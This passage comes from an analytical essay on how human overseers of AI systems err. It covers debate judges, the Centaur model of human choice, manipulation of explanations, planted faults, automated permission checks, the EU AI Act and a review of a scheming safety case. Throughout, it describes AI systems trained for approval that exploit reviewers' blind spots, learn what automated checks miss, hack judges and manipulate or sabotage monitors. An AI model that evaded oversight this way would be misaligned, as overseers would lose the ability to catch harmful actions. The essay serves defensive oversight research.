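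Each of these figures depends on how large a change the researchers made, so they do not show that one side generally matters more. Writing a belief into a judge model's instructions is an extreme change, and a mild prejudice would have had a smaller effect. Likewise, picking the best of 16 drafts applies much less optimisation pressure than training an arguer against the judge for thousands of debates.

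The two causes may also combine, in which case there is no single share to find. Suppose judges make errors at these rates:

| | Ordinary argument | Argument trained on this kind of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has no false belief | 10% | 20% |
| Judge has a false belief | 20% | 60% |

Correcting the judge's belief lowers the error rate in the bottom right cell from 60% to 20%, and so does replacing the trained argument with an ordinary one. Each cause therefore seems to explain two thirds of the failure, which totals more than 100%. Starting from the 10% error rate in the top left cell, each cause alone adds only 10 points. The other 30 points of the 50-point difference between the two cells come from the combination, when the argument is adapted to a belief the judge actually holds.

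No existing experiment fills the bottom right cell. Wells and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, trained debaters against AI judges but did not vary the judges' beliefs. Carro and colleagues varied the judges' beliefs, but their debaters were not trained against those judges and had no information about their beliefs. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to a combined test, since training against its weaker judge produced different tactics, but that judge differed in reasoning ability rather than belief.

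To fill the gap, researchers could train one set of debaters against judges who hold a false belief and another against judges who do not. They could then show both kinds of judge the arguments from both sets and from untrained debaters. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar comparison between proposers and critics saved at different stages of training, but used the same judge throughout.

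## Can human error be modelled, and who gains from the model?

Carro and colleagues knew their AI judges' false beliefs because they had written them into the judges' instructions. With human overseers, researchers have to infer the mistakes from what people approve and reject. That inference can fail even with unlimited data, and a model that predicts people well in one setting may not work in another. A model that does work is also useful to anyone who wants to mislead the people it describes.

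### Mistakes and preferences can look the same

Suppose a rater approves a flattering but inaccurate answer. At least two explanations fit:

- The rater wants accurate answers and mistakenly thinks this one is accurate.
- The rater wants flattering answers and correctly sees that this one is flattering.

Watching for longer may not help, because a rater who approves every flattering answer still fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a set of goals, g, and a planner, p, which turns the goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

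π = p(g).

For any behaviour π and any goals g, some planner makes this equation true, because we can choose the planner that produces π whatever the goals are.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to that minimum, whereas a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify the person's goals and biases separately. Another absurd explanation, that the person has the opposite goals and always acts to defeat them, is hardly longer than the sensible one. The argument is not fully formal, because an explanation's length depends on the programming language used, and someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is shorter.

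Observers therefore also need assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which they cannot learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them all the time, and they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Researchers could build some of these shared assumptions into their models.

One common assumption is that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. It gives the wrong result when errors are systematic. If flattery fools a rater into preferring the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons, the usual calculation treats flattery as worth

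ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

point more than accuracy. In the earlier example based on the work of Shapira and colleagues, a one-point advantage was enough to raise a model's rate of sycophancy from 20% to 83%.

### What a known answer can settle

The overseer's error is R − R*, where R is the score the overseer gives and R* is the correct score. Observers see only R, but if a task has a checkable answer, they can get R* from the task itself instead of inferring it from anyone's behaviour. They can therefore measure errors in mathematics, in programs with thorough tests, and in experiments with planted faults.

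It does not remove the problem when the aim is to explain those errors. Anthropic's testers approved a command known to be dangerous, but they may have misread it or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Similarly, suppose 20 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, and a skilled reviewer (d′ = 2, c = 1) catches only half of them. If a miss does about 6.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, this reviewer balances the two ideally. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, the same reviewer, with the same rates of misses and false alarms, objects far too rarely. Whether the reviewer is making a mistake therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

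Many oversight tasks have no known answer to check against. For example, nobody can tell whether a Claude Code user was wrong to reject a plan without knowing what that user was trying to achieve. Reviewers of safety research face the same difficulty when they must decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Wei Dai's question about how anyone would set ε, in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also arises from this difficulty.

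Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes with known answers. One is a task that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, so that the experts' verdict can stand in for R*. The other is a finished research project whose results appeared after the AI's training data ended. Both would let researchers measure otherwise unmeasurable errors, but researchers would still have to assume that people err in similar ways on the real task. The experts' verdict also hides any error the experts share, and finished projects probably overrepresent questions that somebody managed to settle.

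The difficulty is greater for the defender than for the attacker. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who can predict a person's behaviour perfectly cannot separate the person's goals from their mistakes. An AI trained for approval may need only the prediction, since its reward depends on R. Someone trying to reduce errors also needs R*. Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation as pushing people into situations where their behaviour serves their own goals very badly, so identifying it requires R* too.

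### How well Centaur predicts people

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, an AI model that predicts human choices. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions, the participant's choices and their results, and Centaur learned to predict the participant's next choice.

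Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried experiments that were not in the collection. They scored each model by the probability it had given to the choice a person actually made. Their averages correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric means):

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
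| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from Psych-101 | 19% | 15% | (none available) |

The rows cannot be compared with each other, because some experiments allow more possible responses than others. Centaur did best in every row, and it beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers had such a model. However, the comparison may overstate Centaur's advantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists normally fit a specialised model to each individual and test it on that individual's later choices, whereas here each specialised model had to predict the choices of people it had not been fitted to.

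### Predicting a choice without understanding the task

Predicting a person's next choice can be easy if the person tends to make the same choice each time. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a model that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time, but it couldn't identify which dangerous commands people refuse.

Namazova and colleagues therefore tested whether Centaur behaved like a person when given only its own earlier choices. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, and halfway through, the option that paid out more often becomes the worse one. People notice after several trials and switch. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. It had nevertheless predicted the choices in a reference data set better than the original Llama did, but a simple learning model generated those choices,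 so this comparison is only indirect evidence about people.

The other two tasks used human data. In a gambling game from Centaur's own training collection, people explore more when they have more turns left, and Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in the same game and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. A simulation can match people's average score without matching how their choices change over time, which may explain some of the disagreement. On a card-sorting test outside its training collection, Centaur predicted people less well than a specialised model, and it made far more errors than people when it played by itself.

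Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur used the instructions given to participants. In the four tasks on which it had performed best, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed instructions would have chosen J every time and so predicted people badly. With these instructions, and with none at all, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two tasks it beat them even when the researchers had removed everything except the sequence of choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already raised the same concern. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it was using some of the context, but much of its success seems to come from regularities in how people answer, such as a tendency to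 repeat or alternate.

An overseer model with this weakness might learn that a particular reviewer approves most things, and even that approvals come in runs, without learning which features of a bad argument fool the reviewer.

Other critics doubt that Centaur has human limitations. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Many of the oversight errors described earlier come from limited attention and memory, so a simulated reviewer that could remember everything would be a poor guide to how many prompts a real one can handle.

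*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the broader objection that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a human mind produced it, and so models behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system works as people do. This matters less to an attacker, who could exploit a prediction without knowing why it holds, than to a designer who wants to change the conditions that cause errors. The designer needs to know the causes, because a pattern that holds under the old conditions may disappear under the new ones.

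Some researchers are more optimistic. According to *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), models like Centaur can generate behaviour that is often difficult to distinguish from people's, though they need continual checks against unseen human data. Almost no such data exist for oversight. Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and simple decisions, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it is strongly biased towards educated people in rich Western countries and includes little about individual differences. It is still unknown whether a model can generalise from choices between slot machines to judgements of a long technical argument.

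### Mistakes that a colleague would not make

A model of overseers may also fail to transfer because the work they review has changed. Reviewers learn from experience where their colleagues tend to make mistakes. Bowkis et al. argue that this experience may mislead reviewers about AI agents, whose cognitive architecture differs fundamentally from a person's and will therefore produce different mistakes.

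Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The AI under test might see the name and behave well because of it, which would invalidate the result. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check it. The same information could also leak through features that no reviewer would examine, because language models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues.

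If this is right, a reviewer's error rate on human research could be lower than their error rate on AI research, even if the two contain equally many mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues offer examples and reasoning for this but no measurements. The study by Beck and colleagues is related, since its wrong figures imitated mistakes language models had made. But a person could easily make the same mistakes, and workers mostly missed the ones that required understanding the task's rules, so difficulty seems to have mattered more than strangeness.

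Strange mistakes may also be easier to deal with than persuasive ones. Once somebody has pointed out the file name problem, any reviewer can look for it. Copies of the same AI model are likely to repeat the same mistake, so one discovery could help reviewers check all of them, at least until a new model makes new mistakes. But if models are trained for approval and reviewers start rejecting work with revealing file names, training will reduce that mistake and leave the ones reviewers still don't recognise.

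### The same model can help or harm

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin showed that even a small model of human judgement can be useful. They studied four tasks: estimating whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in a text, and detecting toxic language. In each, an AI recommended an answer and displayed which features had supposedly influenced it. They recorded how 272 people responded and trained a simple neural network to predict whether a person would accept the recommendation. Its accuracy ranged from 65% for bias detection to 79% for reoffending.

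They then used the network to choose explanations that would lead people to accept recommendations that were probably right and reject those that were probably wrong. They judged which were which by combining a person's independent judgement with the AI's. People were significantly more accurate with these explanations than with two standard kinds in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic language task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

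The same model of human behaviour could also make people's decisions less fair, usually without their noticing. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple psychological model of trust worked almost as well for an adversarial AI as one learned from data.

People didn't notice the helpful changes either. They rated the new explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, although the researchers had chosen them for their effect on people rather than for how accurately they described the AI. So even the beneficial use improved decisions by steering people, not by helping them understand the AI. To know which way to steer, the developer also needed a better estimate of the right answer than the person or the AI had alone.

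Li and Yin conclude that developers need to secure data about how people interact with AI, because others could use it to build such models. Securing the data would make the most accurate models harder to build. But if a simple model based on published psychology is nearly as good, restricting data can offer only limited protection.

### Strengthening people against manipulation

In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI*, an Alignment Forum post drafted in October 2022, Tom Davidson argues for deliberately studying human weaknesses. Developers would have AIs try to persuade people of falsehoods under controlled conditions. Other AIs would identify the techniques that worked and describe them in terms people can understand. Developers could then teach overseers to recognise the techniques, train specialised detectors to flag them and train ordinary models not to use them. People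 would check a random sample of the flags. Davidson wants developers to repeat this with each new generation of models, to find its persuasion techniques before anyone faces them in real use.

Detectors could also use weaker evidence. Davidson suggests measuring how much more often an AI uses a certain kind of argument when it is lying. Suppose that 10% of an AI's arguments on some subject are deceptive, and that a certain structure is three times as common in deceptive arguments as in honest ones. When the structure appears, the chance of deception rises from 10% to 25%. That would justify a closer look, though three quarters of the flagged arguments would still be honest.

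One commenter objected that the project would produce dangerous knowledge. If a technique works reliably on people and doesn't take superhuman intelligence to use, criminals, advertisers and autocrats could use it too. Teaching the public to resist it might mean revealing it, and anyone not yet trained would remain exposed. The commenter compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it, and suggested that it might be best to destroy the results after noting how easy they had been to obtain. Another commenter made the same comparison but added that somebody may develop these techniques anyway, because deception at scale is so useful, in which case the research would do less additional harm.

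The first commenter also gave a reason why the findings might be less useful to human criminals. Humans have probably evolved under pressure both to deceive one another and to resist deception, so a technique that works spectacularly well may require abilities that people don't have. This limit would not protect against a highly capable AI.

Davidson compares the method to finding and patching flaws in software. The comparison is weaker for people, because a company can send the same patch to millions of computers, but each person has to learn a defence and may forget it. Defenders seem better placed against attackers when protecting a small group of professional overseers than when protecting the general public, because a company can train its own reviewers without publishing the material. An attacker who obtained that material, though, would know what the reviewers had learned to look for.

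A third objection again concerns unknown answers. Davidson's method needs statements that researchers know to be true or false, and a commenter asked how it could work in philosophy, where people cannot agree on which arguments are good and which are manipulative. In reply, someone suggested developing good reasoning habits on questions with clear answers and applying them to questions without. The commenter thought this might help, but that philosophical reasoning might partly be a different skill.

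### Putting the attacker and the overseer in one model

Davidson's proposal starts from the attacker, yet what it would produce is a description of people's weaknesses. This is true of attacker-side models in general. An AI cannot exploit an overseer's errors without some representation of what the overseer will accept, even if it is only a habit that training has reinforced. A victim-side model, for its part, has to specify what the person will be looking at. The two fit together in one formula for how often an overseer errs:

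error rate = Σ μ(x) h(x),

where μ(x) is how often case x reaches the overseer, h(x) is the probability that the overseer gets it wrong, and the sum runs over all cases. Attacker-side research is mainly about how training changes μ, and victim-side research is mainly about what determines h.

Researchers cannot measure μ and h separately and multiply them, because h can depend on μ. In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets became rare. Someone who had measured only the 7% rate would expect 0.7 misses in 1,000 images with ten targets, but the actual number would be about 3. If training makes an AI's faults rarer, people may become worse at catching those that remain, even if the faults are no better hidden.

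*Can we trust the judge?*, a 2025 proposal by Andreea Zaman, describes an experiment meant to study both sides through a debate with three AI models and a human judge. One debater is an ordinary model. The other has extra training on Psych-101 and may use persuasive techniques such as framing. A third model, also trained on Psych-101, acts as a detector and scores each claim for how likely it is to exploit a known bias. If the score is above a threshold, the system either withholds the claim from the judge or shows it with a warning and asks the judge to reconsider.

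The judge rates the truth of every claim, states a level of confidence, and then picks a winner. Twenty debates of ten claims each would provide 200 judgements instead of 20 verdicts, and would show which claims misled the judge. Zaman would use these judgements to calculate d′ and a related measure, meta-d′, which describes how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is about 0.8 for a judge whose confidence is a good guide. A judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.4, which Zaman would treat as a possible sign of overconfidence or susceptibility to manipulation.

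Zaman hopes the detector would let judges reach the right verdict in two or three rounds instead of five, but nobody has tested the proposal, and Zaman lists several doubts about it. Measuring individual judges' sensitivity and confidence may only help evaluate oversight, not contribute to alignment itself. Training on Psych-101 may produce sophisticated text rather than anything resembling deception. The detector may fail to generalise from psychology experiments to open-ended argument, so it could miss manipulation or flag honest claims. Zaman, who developed the idea while applying for a job, also suspects the essay misjudged how to present its relevance to alignment.

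The criticisms of Centaur strengthen the doubt about training. Psych-101 records what people chose, so training on it teaches a model to choose as people do. This might make the debater more prone to human errors without making it better at causing them in others.

Flagging honest claims by mistake could also do harm. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims are manipulative, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the honest ones. It would flag 8 manipulative claims and 18 honest ones. Some of those 18 might decide the debate, so warning the judge about flagged claims would probably be safer than withholding them.

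The debater and the detector learn from the same data, so the detector could do well in this experiment and still miss anything that Psych-101 doesn't cover. A harder test would add another debater, trained directly against human judges without Psych-101, and count how many of its successful false claims the detector flags.

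## Do the two models call for different safeguards?

A safeguard can make people less likely to misjudge a given case (h in the formula above), or it can change how often each case reaches them (μ). Victim-side research mostly suggests safeguards of the first kind. These can work well against accidental errors, but training can shift an AI's mistakes towards cases where the safeguard doesn't help.

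Suppose 90% of an AI's faults are plain and 10% are subtle, and reviewers miss 20% of the plain ones and 80% of the subtle ones. They miss 26% overall. A better display that cuts the miss rate for plain faults to 5% would lower the overall rate to 12.5%. But if training for approval left only the subtle faults, reviewers would miss 80% of them with or without the new display.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

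One way to reduce automation bias is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it had overlooked the main ingredient.

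Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions", meaning that they push people to think about the case in front of them instead of relying on a general impression of the AI. The three did not differ significantly, so the figures below combine them. They show how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

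| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with the forcing designs than with an immediate suggestion, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs brought no clear gain. The averages suggest that people using these designs were right slightly less often when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%), though the researchers did not report a test of that difference. Because the three designs did about equally well, the experiment is stronger evidence for making people stop and think than for having them decide first.

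People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though neither difference was significant. Across the designs, people who rated the system higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may therefore choose one that lets more errors through. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, a rise that could be due to chance.

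Other evidence suggests that much of the problem remains even when people decide first. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people stated their own probabilities before consulting the AI, yet only 38% ended up with the right answer when the AI was wrong. Because everyone stated their probabilities first, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done otherwise.

An early commitment also helps only if the person's own answer has a reasonable chance of being right. In the meal experiment, people without an AI correctly answered about half of the questions the AI got wrong. If training left an AI making mistakes only on questions that one person in ten can answer alone, deciding first would preserve far fewer correct answers.

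### Planting known faults

Airports test baggage screeners with planted cases. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted a threat.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport were shown over four years. About 100 images per person gave a score with a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. A value of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and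 colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person.

If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability should rise to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Getting from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a test nearly four times as long, or almost 400 planted images. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect about 13,000 bags to see that many. At the same rate, a developer would have to answer about 3,400 permission prompts to see 100 planted ones. A company that only wants to know how well its reviewers do on average can pool their results and give each person far fewer planted prompts.

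The airport also recruited people to carry real prohibited items through security in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better in these tests. Because a covert test involves someone trying to get past the screener, this suggests that a victim-side measurement can predict how people will do against an opponent. Buser and colleagues note that an earlier study found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

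These results show that planted images measure skill, but not that planting them improves it. Airports also use the method to keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop finding them. The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so it gave no false-alarm rate. Systems that show complete pre-recorded bags can measure that rate by including harmless ones.

Reviewers may also be able to tell which cases are planted. Buser and colleagues cite a survey in which screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that unrealistic images could make the method less effective. A reviewer who spots planted commands because they look out of place would get a high score without being any better at spotting real ones.

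If an AI's errors are selected for getting past reviewers, the value of a test that plants faults depends on which faults it uses. A company that plants typical past mistakes will learn only how well reviewers catch those. It could instead train an AI to get faults past its reviewers and plant the ones that succeed, which would combine an attacker-side choice of cases with a victim-side measurement.

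### Adding a second reviewer

Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose two such people review every command and either of them can stop it. If their misses are independent, together they will stop

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%.

If they miss exactly the same commands, they will still stop only 13.6%. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, they will stop

1 − (0.864² + ρ × 0.864 × 0.136),

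which is about 19% when ρ is 0.5. Adding reviewers is also an expensive way to make up for weak ones. Even with independent misses, it would take 16 people to stop 90% of dangerous commands. If each of them also refused 3% of harmless commands, independently of the others, the group would refuse 39% of all harmless work.

Real errors often overlap, as they did between Anthropic's testers and its automated check.

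In a second flight simulator experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer aid did not flag, and having a partner made no significant difference. Two people who each missed 1.85 events independently would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six. However, the partners shared one screen, only one of them pressed the buttons, and the other also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were far from independent reviewers. A partner can also make people try less hard. Skitka cites an experiment in which people spotting brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

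Overlap in what reviewers miss matters even more against an adversary, since a second reviewer adds nothing if the AI can predict what both will miss. If it can predict only the first reviewer's misses, the second will still stop 13.6%, assuming independent misses. The correlation between reviewers' errors and what the AI can learn about each reviewer therefore both matter as much as their error rates. Keeping one reviewer's decisions out of the training data would probably help, since training could not then reward the AI for getting past that reviewer.

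### Fewer approvals and automated checks

If people approve prompts carelessly because there are so many, a company can ask for approval only on decisions that matter. Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission prompts.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) argues that reducing the number of approvals won't be enough if people can still approve things they don't understand. An agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". Lumbroso proposes that an agent state, for every important decision, what would have led it to choose differently, in a form that someone else can check. The agent that proposed "terraform destroy" could have added that it would not run the command if the state file listed anything besides the duplicates. Grigorev could then have opened the file and seen that it listed other things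 too.

Lumbroso supports this proposal mainly with personal experience of working with AI, offered as illustration and not as controlled evidence. An agent could also give a false condition, which a check might catch, or leave out the condition that matters, so that nobody can check it.

Automated checks can reduce the number of prompts further. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. Anthropic reported that the two-stage version of its check misses 17% of dangerous commands and flags 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, the check would flag about 17 dangerous commands and 4 harmless ones. Most of the 21 commands a person reviews would then be dangerous, which should make the person less likely to overlook one. But about 3 dangerous commands would pass the check without the person ever seeing them.

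If training taught the agent what the check misses, all 20 dangerous commands might pass, however alert the reviewer was. Auditing a random sample of 100 passed commands would probably reveal the change. The sample would contain at least one dangerous command about 28% of the time if 3 had passed, and about 88% of the time if 20 had. The auditor would still have to recognise the command as dangerous, and people tend to miss the same commands as the check.

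### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What it assumes about error | Which model recommends it | Evidence | If errors are selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, weightier approvals | People stop reading frequent, routine prompts | Victim-side | Users reject plans more often than prompts, though perhaps for other reasons | Harm can move to steps that nobody approves |
| Automated checks before human review | Software can catch dangers that tired people miss | Both | Anthropic's check blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands | The AI can learn what the check misses |
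| Planted test cases | Researchers can reproduce the faults that matter | Both | Scores predicted covert test results, as Buser and colleagues found | Works if the planted faults include ones an AI would choose |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer distorts people's judgement | Victim-side | Forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues found | Little help where people's own answers are wrong |
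| Arguments for both sides | People lack a fact or objection that an opponent could supply | Mainly attacker-side | Mixed: clearest when judges cannot see the source material | Can hold up if the honest side argues well, but training can produce judge hacking |
| Several independent reviewers | Reviewers make different mistakes | Both | Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals | Fails where reviewers share a blind spot |

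Both models can support the same safeguard but imply different designs for it. For example, a company that tests reviewers with planted faults would, if it were worried about accidents, use faults that resemble everyday mistakes and choose attentive, well-rested reviewers. If it were worried about selection, it would use faults that an AI had learned to get past people and choose reviewers whose errors differ. The same testing system can do both, so the two approaches are mostly complementary for this safeguard.

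Some safeguards help with only one of the risks. Shorter shifts and clearer prompts would prevent many accidental approvals, but they would not stop a false argument that can mislead a rested expert. Spending the same money on detecting deception could catch more such arguments, but it would not have helped Grigorev, whose agent proposed the harmful command openly. Backups that an agent cannot delete protect against both risks, because they work whatever the reason for the mistaken approval.

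### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so a coding agent on a developer's laptop would not normally count as high-risk. Point 4(b) in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

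These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, before the original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For other high-risk systems, the duties start in 2028.

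In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that the awareness duty, as written, will achieve much. It falls on the company that provides the system, but the organisation using it controls workload, training and other causes of automation bias. Providers may decide that a written warning is enough. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a single wrong approval rarely proves bias and the correct decision is often unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier want regulators to require measures that actually reduce the bias, based on current research.

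Skitka's second experiment provides some evidence that awareness can help. Students who had learned about the two kinds of automation error followed the aid's wrong advice 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 times for students with ordinary instructions. Their training went beyond a warning because it also explained how to prevent the errors. Telling other students that they must verify the aid's advice did not significantly reduce these errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message.

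None of the training reduced how many events students missed when the aid was silent. Knowing about automation bias may prompt people to check advice they see, but it doesn't help them know when to look if no advice appears.

Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate checks should be more independent than those of Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen. But a false match that looks convincing to one trained person will often look convincing to another.

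The article names automation bias but does not mention an AI whose mistakes have come to match its overseers' weaknesses. A warning and a stop button are of little use to someone who cannot recognise harmful output. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

### An outside review of a safety case

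In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it relied on human oversight without enough evidence (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because a misaligned AI would need basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

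Google DeepMind inferred the need for such skill from how companies oversee their employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to be equally skilled. Barrett and colleagues reply that people can cause severe harm without hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Another of their examples, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that a harmful change can get past ordinary controls by accident.

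They also doubt that overseeing an AI is like overseeing an employee. An AI can produce work faster and in greater volume than people can review it, and many copies of one model can share the same fault. Barrett and colleagues list automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the AI's own outputs among the reasons reviewers can fail. Google DeepMind's tests had found that current models can sometimes influence people's decisions without being detected. If AI systems also help write the monitors and logs that people rely on, mistakes or sabotage there could weaken oversight.

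Google DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They had little contact with the company, so the company may have had evidence they did not see.

How much stealth an AI needs depends on how well people check its work. If reviewers approve 86% of plainly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, an AI might do serious damage without hiding anything, so its failure on a stealth test would be little reassurance. A developer who uses such a failure as evidence of safety would first have to measure how often its own reviewers miss harmful actions, including actions an AI has learned to get past them. The debate safety case described earlier has the same problem, but it at least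 includes an explicit limit on how much human error it can tolerate.
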